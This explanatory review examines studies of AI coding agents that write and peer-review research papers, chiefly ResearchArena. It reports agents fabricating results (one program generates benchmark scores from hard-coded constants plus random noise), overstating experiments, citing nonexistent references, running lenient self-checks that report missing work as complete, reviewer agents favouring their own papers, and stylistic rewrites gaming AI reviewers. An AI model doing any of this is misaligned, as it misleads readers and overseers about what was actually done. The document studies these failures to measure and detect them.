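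The AI reviewers were also useful at times. One noticed that a paper gave the same statistic as 0.0148 in the text and 0.005 in a table. A text-only reviewer can catch this kind of error because both numbers are in the manuscript.

Papers in which AI did at least 95% of the work at every stage made up 23% of the submissions but only 15% of the 48 papers the organisers accepted. Bianchi and colleagues take this as a sign that better papers had more human involvement, though with so few accepted papers the difference could be due to chance.

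The same reviewing system gave quite different results on human papers. Baumann and colleagues ran it with newer models on their 60 submissions to ICLR 2026. The GPT-based reviewer gave an average score of 7.3 and the Claude-based one 6.1, both far above the human reviewers' average of 4.3. GPT was the more lenient of the two here, although it had been the strictest of the three at Agents4Science.

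An AI reviewer's scores also depend on its instructions. *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (2026) compared five AI reviewers with human ones on 120 ICLR papers. Under standard instructions, all five scored the papers higher than people had, by between 0.4 and 2.9 points. Under strict instructions, three scored them lower. An AI reviewer's average score therefore means little until someone has compared it with human scores for the same kind of paper. SAR has been calibrated this way on human submissions to ICLR, but the results for FARS suggest that the calibration does not carry over to AI-written papers.

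AI reviewers also respond to style. Baumann and colleagues gave a language model a paper together with its AI review and had it rewrite the text without improving the science. The AI reviewers then scored the new version 0.45 points higher on average, which is more than the difference between Claude Code and FARS under SAR. Jiang and Ng hope that AI reviewing can speed up automated research by giving it an automatic measure of quality, much like the score in Karpathy's loop. But an agent trying to raise its score could do so by rewriting its papers, without running any new experiments.

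## What changes when reviewers can inspect the code and logs?

Average scores fall for all three agents, and different papers rank highest. Zhang and colleagues ran a second evaluation, peer review (PR), in which AI reviewers read each paper alongside its code, logs and result files. Claude Code's average fell from 5.45 under SAR to 4.59 under PR, Codex's from 4.93 to 4.51, and Kimi Code's from 4.24 to 3.38. Access to the files may explain only part of these changes, because PR also used different reviewers, instructions and a different scale.

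### How PR works

The three agents that wrote the papers also reviewed them. Each reviewed all 117, including its own, for a total of 351 reviews. Each review contains an overall score and separate scores for novelty, soundness, significance, clarity, reproducibility, experimental rigor, references, reference integrity and results integrity. The references score covers whether the paper discusses the right earlier work. For reference integrity, the reviewer uses online databases such as Semantic Scholar to check that the cited publications exist and that their authors, titles and venues are correct.

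Checking the integrity of the results takes the most work. The reviewer has to compare every number in the paper's tables with `results.json`, look in the logs for signs of real training runs, and check that the code implements the method in the paper. A nonexistent reference or a number that contradicts the result files is grounds for automatic rejection, however good the idea. A paper with flawless files still needs a contribution worth publishing.

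Reviewers could read the files but not change them. Otherwise, a coding agent that found a bug might fix it, or rerun a script and overwrite the old results, and the next reviewer would be comparing the paper with files that its author never produced. The drawback is that a reviewer can't rerun an experiment in place and has to judge from the code and logs whether the saved results are real. Comparing the paper's tables with `results.json` won't reveal numbers that a script invented and wrote to that file, because the two will match.

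### The scores

| Agent | SAR average | PR average | Standard error of PR | Best PR score | Papers with PR of 5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 5.45 | 4.59 | 0.12 | 6.0 | 36% |
| Codex | 4.93 | 4.51 | 0.06 | 5.3 | 5% |
| Kimi Code | 4.24 | 3.38 | 0.16 | 5.3 | 3% |

Claude Code's clear lead over Codex under SAR shrinks to 0.08 under PR, too small to be meaningful. Claude Code's study of how to speed up image models by merging redundant parts of their input got the highest PR score, 6.0. All three reviewers gave a 0 to a Kimi Code paper on privacy. Under the guideline, a 0 means that the work is trivial, wrong or fabricated. SAR had given the same paper 5.3, its highest score for any Kimi Code paper.

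That case is extreme, but the two reviews rarely agree on which of an agent's papers are better. In the scores that Zhang and colleagues published for each paper, the correlation between SAR and PR is about 0.2 for Claude Code and close to zero for Codex and Kimi Code. Some of this is noise, and Codex's PR scores vary too little to correlate much with anything. Still, none of the 12 papers that scored 6 or more under SAR scored above 5.33 under PR.

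According to Zhang and colleagues, Codex led on seven of the nine scored dimensions, including reproducibility (7.65), results integrity (7.94) and reference integrity (8.41). Claude Code led on novelty (5.42) and significance (5.23), and Kimi Code came last on all nine. They also describe experimental rigor as the weakest dimension across all agents, with scores from 3.29 to 5.56. This may be true of the average, but it can't be true of each agent, because the highest novelty score was 5.42 and the agent with 5.56 for rigor must therefore have scored lower on novelty.

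### CPU and GPU papers

SAR and PR also disagree about which kind of research the agents do better.

| Agent | SAR, CPU seeds | SAR, GPU seeds | PR, CPU seeds | PR, GPU seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 5.49 | 5.42 | 4.76 | 4.50 |
| Codex | 4.55 | 5.16 | 4.53 | 4.50 |
| Kimi Code | 4.12 | 4.32 | 3.69 | 3.19 |

Under SAR, Codex and Kimi Code did better on the GPU seeds. Under PR, Claude Code and Kimi Code did better on the CPU seeds, and Codex did about equally well on both. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the GPU seeds are well-established fields, such as computer vision, in which agents can write more polished papers with more figures and familiar baselines. But GPU experiments are harder to run. They can run out of memory or become unstable during training, and a reviewer who opens the files then finds incomplete runs and numbers that don't match.

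Most of the gaps between CPU and GPU seeds could be chance. Only Codex's gap of 0.61 under SAR is more than twice its standard error. CPU and GPU seeds differ more clearly in how far scores fell from SAR to PR. The drop was about 0.4 points on CPU seeds and 0.9 points on GPU seeds, and it was larger on GPU seeds for all three agents. Among the 13 fields, datasets and benchmarks had the biggest drop, from the highest SAR average (5.79) to 4.22 under PR.

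These numbers also fit a simpler explanation. Most of the CPU seeds lie outside machine learning, the field SAR was trained on. SAR may underrate papers on those seeds, which would narrow the gap between SAR and PR even if the experiments were no more reliable.

### How much do the reviewers differ?

All three reviewers had the same files, yet their average scores ranged from 2.9 to 5.7.

| Reviewer | Claude Code's papers | Codex's papers | Kimi Code's papers | Average given |
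|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 2.9 | 3.9 | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| Claude Code | 4.6 | 4.0 | 3.2 | 3.9 |
| Kimi Code | 6.2 | 5.7 | 5.0 | 5.7 |

This is a wide spread even for peer review. Tang and colleagues report that when people reviewed the FARS papers on the same scale, the highest and lowest scores for a paper differed by 2.0 points on average. In PR, even the average scores of the strictest and most lenient reviewers differ by 2.8 points.

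Zhang and colleagues conclude that the reviewers differ mainly in severity, and that favouring their own papers plays a minor role. They don't quantify this favouring, but the table allows an estimate. The average of all nine cells is 4.16. The scores Codex gave as a reviewer averaged 1.26 below that, and the scores its papers received averaged 0.38 above it. If only severity and the quality of the papers mattered, Codex would have given its own papers 4.16 − 1.26 + 0.38 = 3.28. It gave them 3.9, which is 0.62 higher. The same calculation gives +0.26 for Claude Code and +0.16 for Kimi Code.

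These three figures are slightly too low because the averages used to calculate them include the generous scores. Compared directly, the agents gave their own papers 4.5 on average and each other's papers 4.0. Each agent counts equally as reviewer and as author in both averages, so differences in severity and paper quality cancel out. Self-favouring therefore raises scores by about half a point, much less than the 2.8 points between the strictest and the most lenient reviewer, so the claim that severity matters more is correct.

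But severity doesn't affect the ranking of the agents, since all of them faced the same three reviewers, while a reviewer favouring its own papers can. Without Codex's reviews, Claude Code's papers would average 5.4 and Codex's about 4.9. The two are nearly tied under PR only because Codex scored its own papers a full point higher than Claude Code's.

Codex may have had good reasons to favour its own papers. Zhang and colleagues report that it found more fabricated results than either of the other two reviewers, and that their manual checks confirmed most of the problems Codex and Claude Code raised. Codex's own papers had the fewest such problems. A reviewer that gives integrity a lot of weight would favour those papers whoever had written them, so some of the apparent self-preference may come from Codex having the same standards as writer and reviewer. Reviews by a fourth model that had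 written none of the papers would help to separate shared standards from self-preference.

### How much of the fall comes from the files?

The scale could explain much of it. As with the human reviews of FARS, the next score below 6 is a 4 in PR but a 5 on the 2025 scale that SAR learned from. If three PR reviewers give a paper 6, 4 and 4, it averages 4.67. On the 2025 scale, the same verdicts could be 6, 5 and 5, which average 5.33.

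That difference of 0.67 is larger than Codex's fall from SAR to PR (0.42) and more than three-quarters of Claude Code's (0.86), which makes the size of both falls hard to interpret. The conversion is rough, because the PR guideline describes a 4 as a plain rejection, while a 5 at ICLR meant marginally below the acceptance threshold.

Scores also depend on the reviewer. With Kimi Code as the only reviewer, all three agents would have scored about 0.8 points higher under PR than under SAR, so access to the files evidently doesn't guarantee a lower score. According to Zhang and colleagues, Kimi Code also made the most superficial integrity checks and raised some false alarms, while the strictest reviewer, Codex, found the most problems. This would make sense if reviewers give lower scores when they actually read the files, though Codex may also be harsher about everything. Having the same agents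 review each paper with and without the files would settle the question, but the study didn't include that test.

The human reviews of FARS give a rough answer, since the volunteers had the files too. Tang and colleagues report that 47 of the 282 reviews recorded an integrity violation, and from their breakdown, those 47 gave an average score of 2.0. Without them, the overall average would rise only from 3.2 to 3.4, still well below SAR's 5.0 for the same system. The files probably influenced some of the other reviews as well, for instance by revealing an unfair comparison that the reviewer didn't count as a violation. Even so, most of the low scores seem to come from ordinary scientific weaknesses.

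### Does any paper reach the bar of a leading conference?

Zhang and colleagues say that none of the 117 papers reaches the bar for acceptance. This depends partly on which of their two bars is used. The PR guideline sets acceptance at 8, while their analysis of the SAR scores uses 6. No paper comes near an average of 8, but one averages exactly 6. They write in the abstract that no paper reaches the bar, but in the introduction that almost all fall below it.

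Requiring an average of 8 is much stricter than ICLR's standard. The accepted papers in the study's ICLR sample averaged 6.54, with a standard deviation of 0.80. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, about 3% of accepted papers averaged 8 or more. *What Drives Paper Acceptance?* (2025) found a similar average of 6.44 for accepted papers from 2017 to 2025, and both acceptances and rejections clustered between 5 and 6.

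By that standard, 17 of the agents' papers, 14 of them by Claude Code, have PR scores in the range where ICLR accepts some papers and rejects others. Human authors can also answer their reviewers before the final decision, which the agents could not do. *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (Kargaran, Nikeghbal et al., 2025) found that the average score at ICLR 2025 rose from 4.78 to 5.15 during this stage.

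This comparison treats a PR score as if a human reviewer at ICLR had given it. Nobody knows whether that is fair, because Zhang and colleagues never ran PR on human-written papers. ICLR papers don't normally face this kind of inspection. ICLR's reviewer guide doesn't require reviewers to read the supplementary material, where authors usually put their code. Human-written papers might also lose points if reviewers compared every number with the logs.

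Human submissions have some of the same faults. ICLR (2026) reports that many submissions to that year's conference cited publications that don't exist or got their details badly wrong. At least three people checked each flagged paper, and the organisers rejected every confirmed case without a full review. This supports the automatic rejection rule in PR, since a real conference enforces a similar one. Because human papers have these faults too, a count of faults in the agents' papers is hard to judge without a count for human ones.

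Without PR scores for human papers, it is unclear how the AI papers compare, and such scores could make them look better or worse. Claude Code's 4.59 would look respectable if accepted human papers also averaged about 5 under PR, but if they averaged 7, the gap would be larger than SAR suggests. Scoring a few dozen accepted and rejected papers with complete public code would be enough for a first estimate.

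The human inspection doesn't fill this gap. For every paper, two of the study's authors jointly examined the manuscript, the artifacts, and the SAR and PR reviews. They concentrated on integrity because it can be checked objectively, for example by comparing a reported number with the result file. They argue that novelty is more subjective and that leading conferences warn reviewers against rejecting a paper only because it lacks novelty. This is a sensible way to run an audit, but it leaves out novelty, the most important criterion in the study's own guideline.

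Zhang and colleagues don't describe the inspection as blind, so the two authors may have known which agent wrote each paper, and they had already seen the AI reviews. They also judged each paper together, so nobody measured how often two people would agree. These problems matter less for the mismatches, which anyone can check in the released papers, code and logs, than for the broader judgement that every paper falls well short of a leading venue's standard. No outside expert in the 13 fields has confirmed that judgement.

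The evidence suggests that very few of the papers, rather than none, meet the bar for acceptance. Claude Code and Codex wrote 234 of the reviews and never gave a score above 6, and no paper reached 6 under both SAR and PR. The volunteers who reviewed FARS had instructions not to penalise short papers and to treat a well-tested negative result as a real contribution, but they still placed very few papers at the bar. Claude Code's papers did better than those of FARS under SAR, so a few of them may be closer to it. A sample of 39 papers can easily contain no acceptances when the true rate is low, so even if a conference rejected all of Claude Code's papers, its true acceptance rate could be as high as about 7%, which is still far below ICLR's 32%.

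## How often do the papers report what their experiments do not show?

In 72 of the 117 papers (62%), the text does not match the code or the results behind it. This happened in 5 of Codex's 39 papers, 28 of Claude Code's 39 and all 39 of Kimi Code's. Zhang and colleagues give lower rates in their abstract and introduction because there they count only papers with two kinds of mismatch at once.

### What the audit counted

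Zhang and colleagues used four categories: "results mismatch only", "setting mismatch only", "both" and "fake reference". A results mismatch is a number in the paper that differs from the output of the experiments, such as the result files or logs. A setting mismatch is a component that the paper describes but the code lacks, or a setting that differs between the paper and the code. "Fake reference" covers citations that match no real publication or have invented authors or other wrong details. A paper can be in this category and in one of the first three.

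| Category | Codex | Claude Code | Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results mismatch only | 2 (5%) | 6 (15%) | 4 (10%) |
| Setting mismatch only | 1 (3%) | 10 (26%) | 5 (13%) |
| Both | 2 (5%) | 12 (31%) | 30 (77%) |
| Any mismatch (sum of the rows above) | 5 (13%) | 28 (72%) | 39 (100%) |
| Fake reference | 3 (8%) | 14 (36%) | 28 (72%) |

The counts come from the project page, except for the "any mismatch" row, which is this reference's own sum. Adding the three rows is valid because no paper appears in more than one of them.

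The mismatch rates that Zhang and colleagues highlight (5% for Codex, 31% for Claude Code and 77% for Kimi Code) come from the "both" row. The worst agent's rate in that row is roughly 15 times the best agent's, but for mismatches of any kind it is about 8 times. Claude Code's rate rises most when any mismatch counts, from under a third of its papers to nearly three quarters. If only wrong numbers count, the rates are still higher than the highlighted ones, at 10% for Codex, 46% for Claude Code and 87% for Kimi Code.

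By these definitions, a paper belongs in the table whether it has one wrong setting or a page of invented results. Zhang and colleagues call all four categories "fabricated results", which is too strong for many of these errors. They don't report how many papers contain numbers that no experiment produced.

The scaffold may have caused some of the setting mismatches. Its writing guideline requires the agent to write the method section by refining the proposal it wrote before running any experiments, instead of starting again. If the agent dropped a component during the experiments, the paper could easily still describe it.

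### What the mismatches look like

Claude Code's "The Algebra of Compiler Passes" studies passes, the steps by which a compiler improves a program. It examines whether running a pass a second time changes anything and whether the order of two passes matters. The paper reports tests on 87 benchmark programs, but the files support only 20. It also relies heavily on synthetic programs and contains reference errors.

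Zhang and colleagues suggest that agents may inflate their claims when experiments turn out weak, but the files don't show the reason for this discrepancy. The agent could also have planned 87 tests, run 20 and forgotten to update the text.

They also use this case to argue that reviewers need access to the artifacts. The three AI reviewers in PR had that access, but it helps only if a reviewer counts the benchmarks. They gave the paper an average of 5.33, and only one of the 117 papers scored higher. At least one of them must have given it a 6 or higher, although their guideline made a mismatch between paper and results grounds for automatic rejection.

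Kimi Code's "DU-VPT", a much worse case, proposes a way to adapt an image model to unfamiliar images while it is in use. Kimi Code typed the benchmark scores into the program as constants. The program produced the score for each supposed run by drawing a random number near the constant, without using any model's output. The published results match the constants almost exactly, and the random variation makes them look like repeated experiments. The paper also reports how much the model forgot during adaptation and how accurately it identified the type of change in the images, but the artifacts contain no code or logs for either analysis.

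"UniSched", also by Kimi Code, describes a scheduling method that its code doesn't implement. Scheduling means deciding when and where a computer runs each task, and the paper studies it on machines that use CXL, a standard for attaching extra memory. The method is supposed to classify tasks using the processor's performance counters, but the classification code has bugs. The result files also contain nonzero migration counts, although the described method implies there should be none, and the reported results and settings don't match the files. Because of these problems, the program's output is little evidence of how the described scheduler would perform.

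Of these three papers, only DU-VPT clearly contains fabricated results, in the sense of numbers that no real experiment produced.

### Fabrication and misattribution

Evidence of this problem predates ResearchArena. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites MLR-Bench, a 2025 benchmark of open-ended machine learning research, in which about 80% of the coding-agent tasks had fabricated or invalidated results. That figure doesn't separate invented numbers from results that were invalid for other reasons.

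Lee and colleagues built their own benchmark with ten scientists, almost all current or former staff of US national laboratories. The scientists proposed 15 unpublished follow-ups to their own papers, in fields such as quantum computing and plasma physics, and set conditions a good follow-up would have to meet. The agents received the original paper with its code and data, the new direction, and explicit rules, such as a requirement that every number trace to a log. The agents had no time limit, and the researchers could relaunch them up to five times to finish incomplete work.

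Nine agents wrote 135 papers. An AI judge, GPT-6-Astra, inspected each paper and its files four times against a list of specific questions, and a paper had to pass every integrity question. Only 21 did: 11 of the 15 by GPT-6-Astra, 6 by GPT-5.6-Sol and 4 by Claude Opus 5.5. No paper by the other six agents passed. In 90 papers the text didn't match the code, in 85 the numbers contradicted the recorded evidence, and 68 described work as complete that the agent had never done. If papers had to pass only 90% of the questions, 31 would pass, all by the same three agents.

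These agents were newer than those in ResearchArena and didn't have to find their own question, so neither older models nor an open-ended assignment fully explains the problem. But the strongest agent passed 11 times out of 15, which suggests that the problem is shrinking.

When Lee and colleagues read 64 of the runs, they found that the agent had checked its own work too leniently in 58. In one, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings, but its launch script included them at only one. It then wrote a program to check whether every experiment had run, but took the list of experiments from the same script. The program reported 41 of 41 complete although four planned experiments were missing, which shows how an agent can make a false claim without inventing anything.

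In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) re-analysed the judge's verdicts to see how common fabrication was. Papers failed 52% of the questions about whether the code matched the paper, 38% of those about whether numbers could be traced, and only 1% of those about hard-coded values. In typical failures, one paper reported 400 rounds of training when the logs showed 320, and another reported ten repetitions when the agent had run nine.

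They then checked individual numbers by hand in a sample of the papers. Of 211 reported results, 53 did not come from the right source. In 47 of those 53 cases (89%, or 81% after adjusting for how they drew the sample), the number was in the agent's files but belonged to something else, such as a different experiment, run or measure. One paper reported the baseline's score of 0.9992 as the proposed method's. Another reported a multiplier of 1.57, but the files contained that value only as a time of 1.57 seconds.

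The remaining six numbers were nowhere in the files. Some came from earlier publications, and others looked like calculations that the agent had made while writing and never saved, so Alfaqeeh and colleagues don't classify even these as fabricated. They conclude that the typical failure is misattribution, in which an agent reports a real number as the result of the wrong experiment. This can mislead readers as badly as fabrication, since presenting a baseline's score as the new method's makes the method look better than it is. But the remedy is different, because an agent could avoid most of these errors by inserting numbers directly from labelled result files instead of retyping them.

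The official judge, GPT-6-Astra, was also one of the agents under test, and more of its papers passed than any other agent's. To see whether this mattered, Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers. It passed 12, while GPT-6-Astra had passed 6, so the number of passes clearly depends on the judge. But both judges found the fewest integrity problems in papers by OpenAI's agents, followed by Anthropic's and then the open-weight models (those whose developers publish the trained model), which include Kimi. The order is the same in ResearchArena.

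The finding that four in five unsupported numbers are misattributed may not hold for the 117 ResearchArena papers. It comes from 135 papers by newer models that started with working code and data, mostly in different fields. Only two of those 135 papers contained hard-coded results. The labelling method could also miss a case like DU-VPT, because an invented score looks supported once a program has saved it in the result files. Zhang and colleagues have released their artifacts, so someone could make the same count for the ResearchArena papers, but they would also need to read the code.

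### Tracing numbers automatically

Searching the agent's files for a number doesn't verify it, because the files can contain thousands of values and almost any short number turns up somewhere. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues searched for numbers they had deliberately made wrong, they found a match for 88%. A plain search also matched 87–95% of the unsupported numbers in the papers, most of which were real values from the wrong place.

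Their own checker compares the words around each number as well. It takes every decimal, percentage and number in scientific notation from the paper, along with the surrounding text or, in a table, the row label, column header and caption. It then lists every value in the result files with its label, such as a column header or a line from a log. Code and the agent's notes don't count, because a number typed there is no evidence that an experiment produced it. When a value in the files matches one in the paper, the checker calculates how well the words match:

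score = |C ∩ E| / √(|C ∪ E| × |C|)

C is the set of words around the number in the paper, and E is the set of words in the label and file path. The numerator counts the words they share, and |C ∪ E| counts all the different words in either set. If C has ten words and E has four, with three in common, the two sets contain 11 different words and the score is 3/√(11 × 10), or about 0.29. The checker requires at least 0.12.

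It then repeats the search with ten slightly altered numbers. For 0.4583, these run from 0.4573 to 0.4593. The original must score higher than all of them, since otherwise the match could be a coincidence.

For example, one paper gave an entropy of 0.8749. The agent's files contained 0.87487 under the label "half_chain_entropy_bits", and the checker certified the paper's number. Another paper gave an error of 0.1000, which matched 24 values in the agent's files. The best match was a configuration setting with a score of 0.11, so the checker did not certify that number.

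When the checker certified a number, human annotators agreed in 78 of 85 cases (92%). But it certified only about a third of the numbers that people could trace, and most of those it left uncertified were fine. A missing certificate is therefore a reason to check a number more closely, but it is not evidence of an error.

Claude Opus 5.5, a language model given the same evidence as the annotators, had the opposite weakness of accepting too many unsupported numbers. It recognised 95% of the traceable numbers but also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, while the checker accepted 7. Of the numbers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues had not used for tuning, 52 were accepted by both methods, and 51 of those were traceable.

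The checker's output also casts doubt on one of the better results in *Into the Unknown*. Claude Opus 5.5 passed slightly more of the judge's integrity questions than GPT-5.6-Sol, but the checker certified only 14% of its numbers, compared with 63% for GPT-5.6-Sol. Only two or three of the judge's questions per paper are about numbers, so an agent can do well by getting the headline results right. Alfaqeeh and colleagues treat this explanation as a hypothesis because they haven't labelled enough of Claude Opus 5.5's numbers to test it.

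### Checking the code behind the numbers

Finding invented scores like DU-VPT's requires reading the code. For *Beyond the Text*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) built ReAgent, a system that reads the code and runs it. ReAgent first lists the paper's claims, with the dataset, settings and score for each, and looks for the code that implements them. It then runs the experiments and compares the results with those in the paper. It may make small repairs, such as correcting a file path, but may not change the method.

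Shen and colleagues tested ReAgent on 188 projects by AutoSOTA, an automated research system that tries to find better-performing AI models. They excluded 92 projects, mostly because a dataset or trained model was unavailable. They audited the other 96 by hand, using AI models to suggest possible problems, and found inconsistencies in 28 (29%). In ten projects the code differed substantially from the described method, and in seven, test data or answers had leaked into the development of the model. Only one project had hard-coded results, which again suggests that inventing results is rarer than misreporting them in other ways.

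They could reproduce the reported scores in 33 projects, but in eight of these the code didn't match the text. A report can explain a score wrongly even when the score is reproducible. In one project, for instance, the report credited an improvement to one technique, but the code used another.

In 78% of projects, ReAgent correctly judged whether the code matched the text. The published rates imply that it flagged 39 projects, 16 of them wrongly. It was right about both the code and the reproduced results in 71% of projects, compared with 35% for Codex on the same task. ReAgent is therefore useful for choosing which papers a person should inspect, but too unreliable to reject papers by itself.

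### How common are these errors in human-written papers?

Zhang and colleagues have no such counts for human-written papers, but other studies allow a partial comparison for references.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. They looked up the titles in large databases and counted those they couldn't find. Because the databases also lack some real publications, they measured only the increase in unmatched titles since language models came into wide use. They estimate that by August 2025, 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central (an archive of biomedical journal articles) and 1.91% on SSRN (which hosts mainly social science and law) pointed to works that don't exist. The papers have human authors, but the errors are more common in those whose wording suggests the use of a language model.

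The agents' rates can be roughly compared with these. If every flagged ResearchArena paper had one bad reference, the share of bad references would be 0.6% for Codex, 2.4% for Claude Code and 6.8% for Kimi Code. The true shares could be higher, since a paper may contain several. But Zhang and colleagues say that most of the bad citations are to real papers with the wrong authors or venue, which Zhao and colleagues would not count. Codex may therefore be about as reliable as recent human authors. Kimi Code is probably worse, unless nearly all its errors are wrong authors or venues.

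Estimates for human authors also vary widely. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) summarises a study in *The Lancet* that found a fabricated reference in one of every 2,828 biomedical papers in 2023, one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026. Zhao and colleagues' estimate is far higher, at 0.27% of references, or about one nonexistent reference for every seven of the PubMed Central papers they examined, which average about 51 references each. Both studies found a steep rise, but the *Lancet* study counted specific fabricated references while Zhao and colleagues estimated an overall excess, which may account for part of the gap.

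Other leading computer science conferences besides ICLR have this problem. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) examined every paper from three major language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025 and found nearly 300 with at least one nonexistent reference, half of them from the most recent conference, EMNLP 2025. According to *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (2026), the company GPTZero found nonexistent references that reviewers had missed in 50 ICLR submissions, and more than 100 such references in published NeurIPS papers. Peer review doesn't remove many of them. Zhao and colleagues followed biology preprints through to journal publication and found that 85% of the nonexistent references remained.

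Comparable evidence about numbers is much harder to find. The closest figure comes from psychology, where researchers often report a p-value, a measure of how surprising a result would be if there were no real effect. A program called statcheck recalculates p-values from other numbers in the same sentence. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite a 2016 study that ran statcheck on roughly 250,000 p-values and found that about half of the papers had at least one that didn't match the other numbers. These papers appeared long before modern language models, and the errors were mostly inadvertent.

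So human authors also publish many wrong numbers, but that rate can't be compared with Codex's 13% or Claude Code's 72%. Statcheck compares numbers within a paper, so it would miss invented data that are consistent with each other, while Zhang and colleagues compared each paper with its code and logs. A fair comparison would require the same audit of human-written computer science papers. This would be difficult because human authors rarely publish the full output of their experiments, and without it an auditor would miss many mismatches like those visible in the agents' files.

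## Why are the experiments too weak, and would more compute or better scaffolding help?

Even an accurately reported experiment can be too small to support a paper's claims. Zhang and colleagues judged that 58 of the 117 papers (50%) had experiments that were underpowered in this way. In 28 papers (24%), they found a plan/execution mismatch, meaning the agent never ran an experiment it had planned, or ran it differently. Codex's papers did not improve when it had faster hardware, though that test can't rule out limited compute as a cause of the weak experiments. Better scaffolds prevent some errors, but there is much less evidence that they lead agents to design better experiments.

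### Short plans and unfinished plans

Under the study's definition, an experiment is underpowered if it uses one small dataset where readers would expect several, one model size where they would expect a range, or one random seed for a comparison that depends on chance. Papers presented as pilot or feasibility studies also count if their evidence is limited.

| | Claude Code | Codex | Kimi Code |
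|---|---|---|---|
| Planned experiments per paper | 10.6 | 5.7 | 13.2 |
| Underpowered, CPU seeds | 13.3% | 40.0% | 66.7% |
| Underpowered, GPU seeds | 33.3% | 41.7% | 91.7% |
| Underpowered, all papers | 25.6% | 41.0% | 82.1% |
| Plan/execution mismatch, CPU seeds | 13.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Plan/execution mismatch, GPU seeds | 20.8% | 12.5% | 33.3% |
| Plan/execution mismatch, all papers | 17.9% | 20.5% | 33.3% |

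Zhang and colleagues see a trade-off between planning enough experiments and being able to finish them. Codex planned the fewest, which kept its plans achievable but left its papers with little evidence. Kimi Code planned more than twice as many, couldn't carry them all out, and had the highest rates of both thin evidence and unfinished plans.

The figures support only part of this explanation. Claude Code planned almost twice as many experiments as Codex and had the lowest rate of both problems, so an ambitious plan doesn't have to fail. Codex also wasn't especially good at following its short plans. It had a mismatch in 8 papers, compared with 7 for Claude Code, even though a longer plan has more steps that can go wrong. Codex had 3.6 papers with a mismatch per 100 planned experiments, compared with 2.5 for Kimi Code and 1.7 for Claude Code.

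The time each agent spent explains more. The average project time divided by the number of planned experiments was about 74 minutes for Claude Code, 72 for Codex and 19 for Kimi Code. At Claude Code's pace, the average Kimi Code project would have taken 16 hours instead of 4.1. Some Claude Code runs lasted more than 40 hours, so a time limit probably didn't force Kimi Code to stop so early.

Underpowered experiments were more common on GPU seeds (56%) than on CPU seeds (40%). Zhang and colleagues suggest that GPU research is broader in scope, so the same small experiment falls further short. Codex's papers, however, were underpowered almost as often on CPU seeds (6 of 15) as on GPU seeds (10 of 24). Codex had a higher mismatch rate on CPU seeds, but this reflects only 5 CPU papers and 3 GPU papers and could be chance.

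Some "underpowered" labels may partly reflect the scaffold's unclear instructions on random seeds. A paper is also more likely to get this label if the agent honestly calls its work a pilot. The written definition of the mismatch category includes differences between the files and the manuscript, so it should cover the 35 Kimi Code papers with a setting mismatch. Only 13 of them have the label, so the study evidently applied a narrower rule.

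All three agents also tended to compare their methods with older baselines, even when their own related-work sections discussed newer ones. Even a large experiment of this kind can fail to show progress, because the newer methods may already do better.

### Three research styles

Zhang and colleagues describe the agents as having distinct "personas", with Claude Code as a full-stack researcher, Codex as an empirical scientist and Kimi Code as a system builder. They used titles and abstracts to sort the papers into empirical studies, new methods and new benchmarks, and also measured the papers' structure.

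| | Claude Code | Codex | Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical studies | 46% | 87% | 10% |
| New methods | 46% | 13% | 79% |
| New benchmarks | 8% | 0% | 10% |
| Titles that are questions | 10% | 28% | 0% |
| Average length in words | 4,023 | 3,421 | 2,461 |
| Figures per paper | 4.8 | 4.1 | 0.8 |
| Equations per paper | 3.8 | 2.3 | 4.0 |

Codex's papers typically address a narrow question about existing methods, as in "How Much Signal Is in Early Training Trajectories?". Kimi Code's papers tend to propose a system with an acronym for a name, such as "VAST" or "CAGER", and have the most equations but the fewest figures.

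These differences are too large to be chance, even if an agent's three papers on the same seed are somewhat alike. Codex wrote 34 empirical studies and Kimi Code wrote four. But three papers per seed are too few to show whether an agent's style varies from field to field. The study also can't show what causes a style, because each agent combines a language model with a product that has its own instructions and tools, and no model ran in more than one product. Running all three models in the same product would help separate the model's effect from the product's. This is feasible, since *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ran six models inside Claude Code, four of them from companies other than Anthropic.

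Zhang and colleagues credit Codex's empirical style for its relatively honest papers. With only three agents, any other trait unique to Codex would explain this equally well, and the counts suggest that an empirical style is not enough to make papers honest. All of Kimi Code's papers, including its four empirical studies, had a mismatch between the text and the files. Only 11 of Claude Code's papers had no mismatch, so at least 7 of its 18 empirical studies (39%) had one. At most 5 of Codex's 34 empirical studies (15%) did.

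### Three examples

Claude Code's "When Do Causal Discovery Algorithms Disagree?" has a good idea but weak evidence. Causal discovery algorithms try to infer from data which variables influence others, relying on assumptions that may be false. The paper examines whether the data can reveal when an assumption fails. It finds that problems with the distribution of the data, such as an unexpected pattern of random noise, are easier to detect than problems with the causal structure, such as a hidden common cause. Its tests for structural problems did little better than guessing.

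Zhang and colleagues consider this a useful observation. However, the paper's results were not strong, the experimental settings in its files were chaotic, and it sometimes highlighted its own method where that method was neither best nor second best. Its SAR score of 6.3 tied for the highest in the study, but its PR score was only 4.67.

Codex's "Do Corruption-Family Text Residuals Help Zero-Shot CLIP?" is tidier but very narrow. CLIP is a model that can classify images by matching them to written descriptions, and the paper tests whether adjusting the descriptions helps when images are blurred or otherwise damaged. Codex tested only one version of CLIP, on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny images in ten classes. The adjustments didn't help, but a result from one model and one dataset is weak evidence about other models or more realistic images. Hardware probably wasn't the obstacle,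 because Codex didn't retrain CLIP and a 48 GB GPU can easily run several versions of it.

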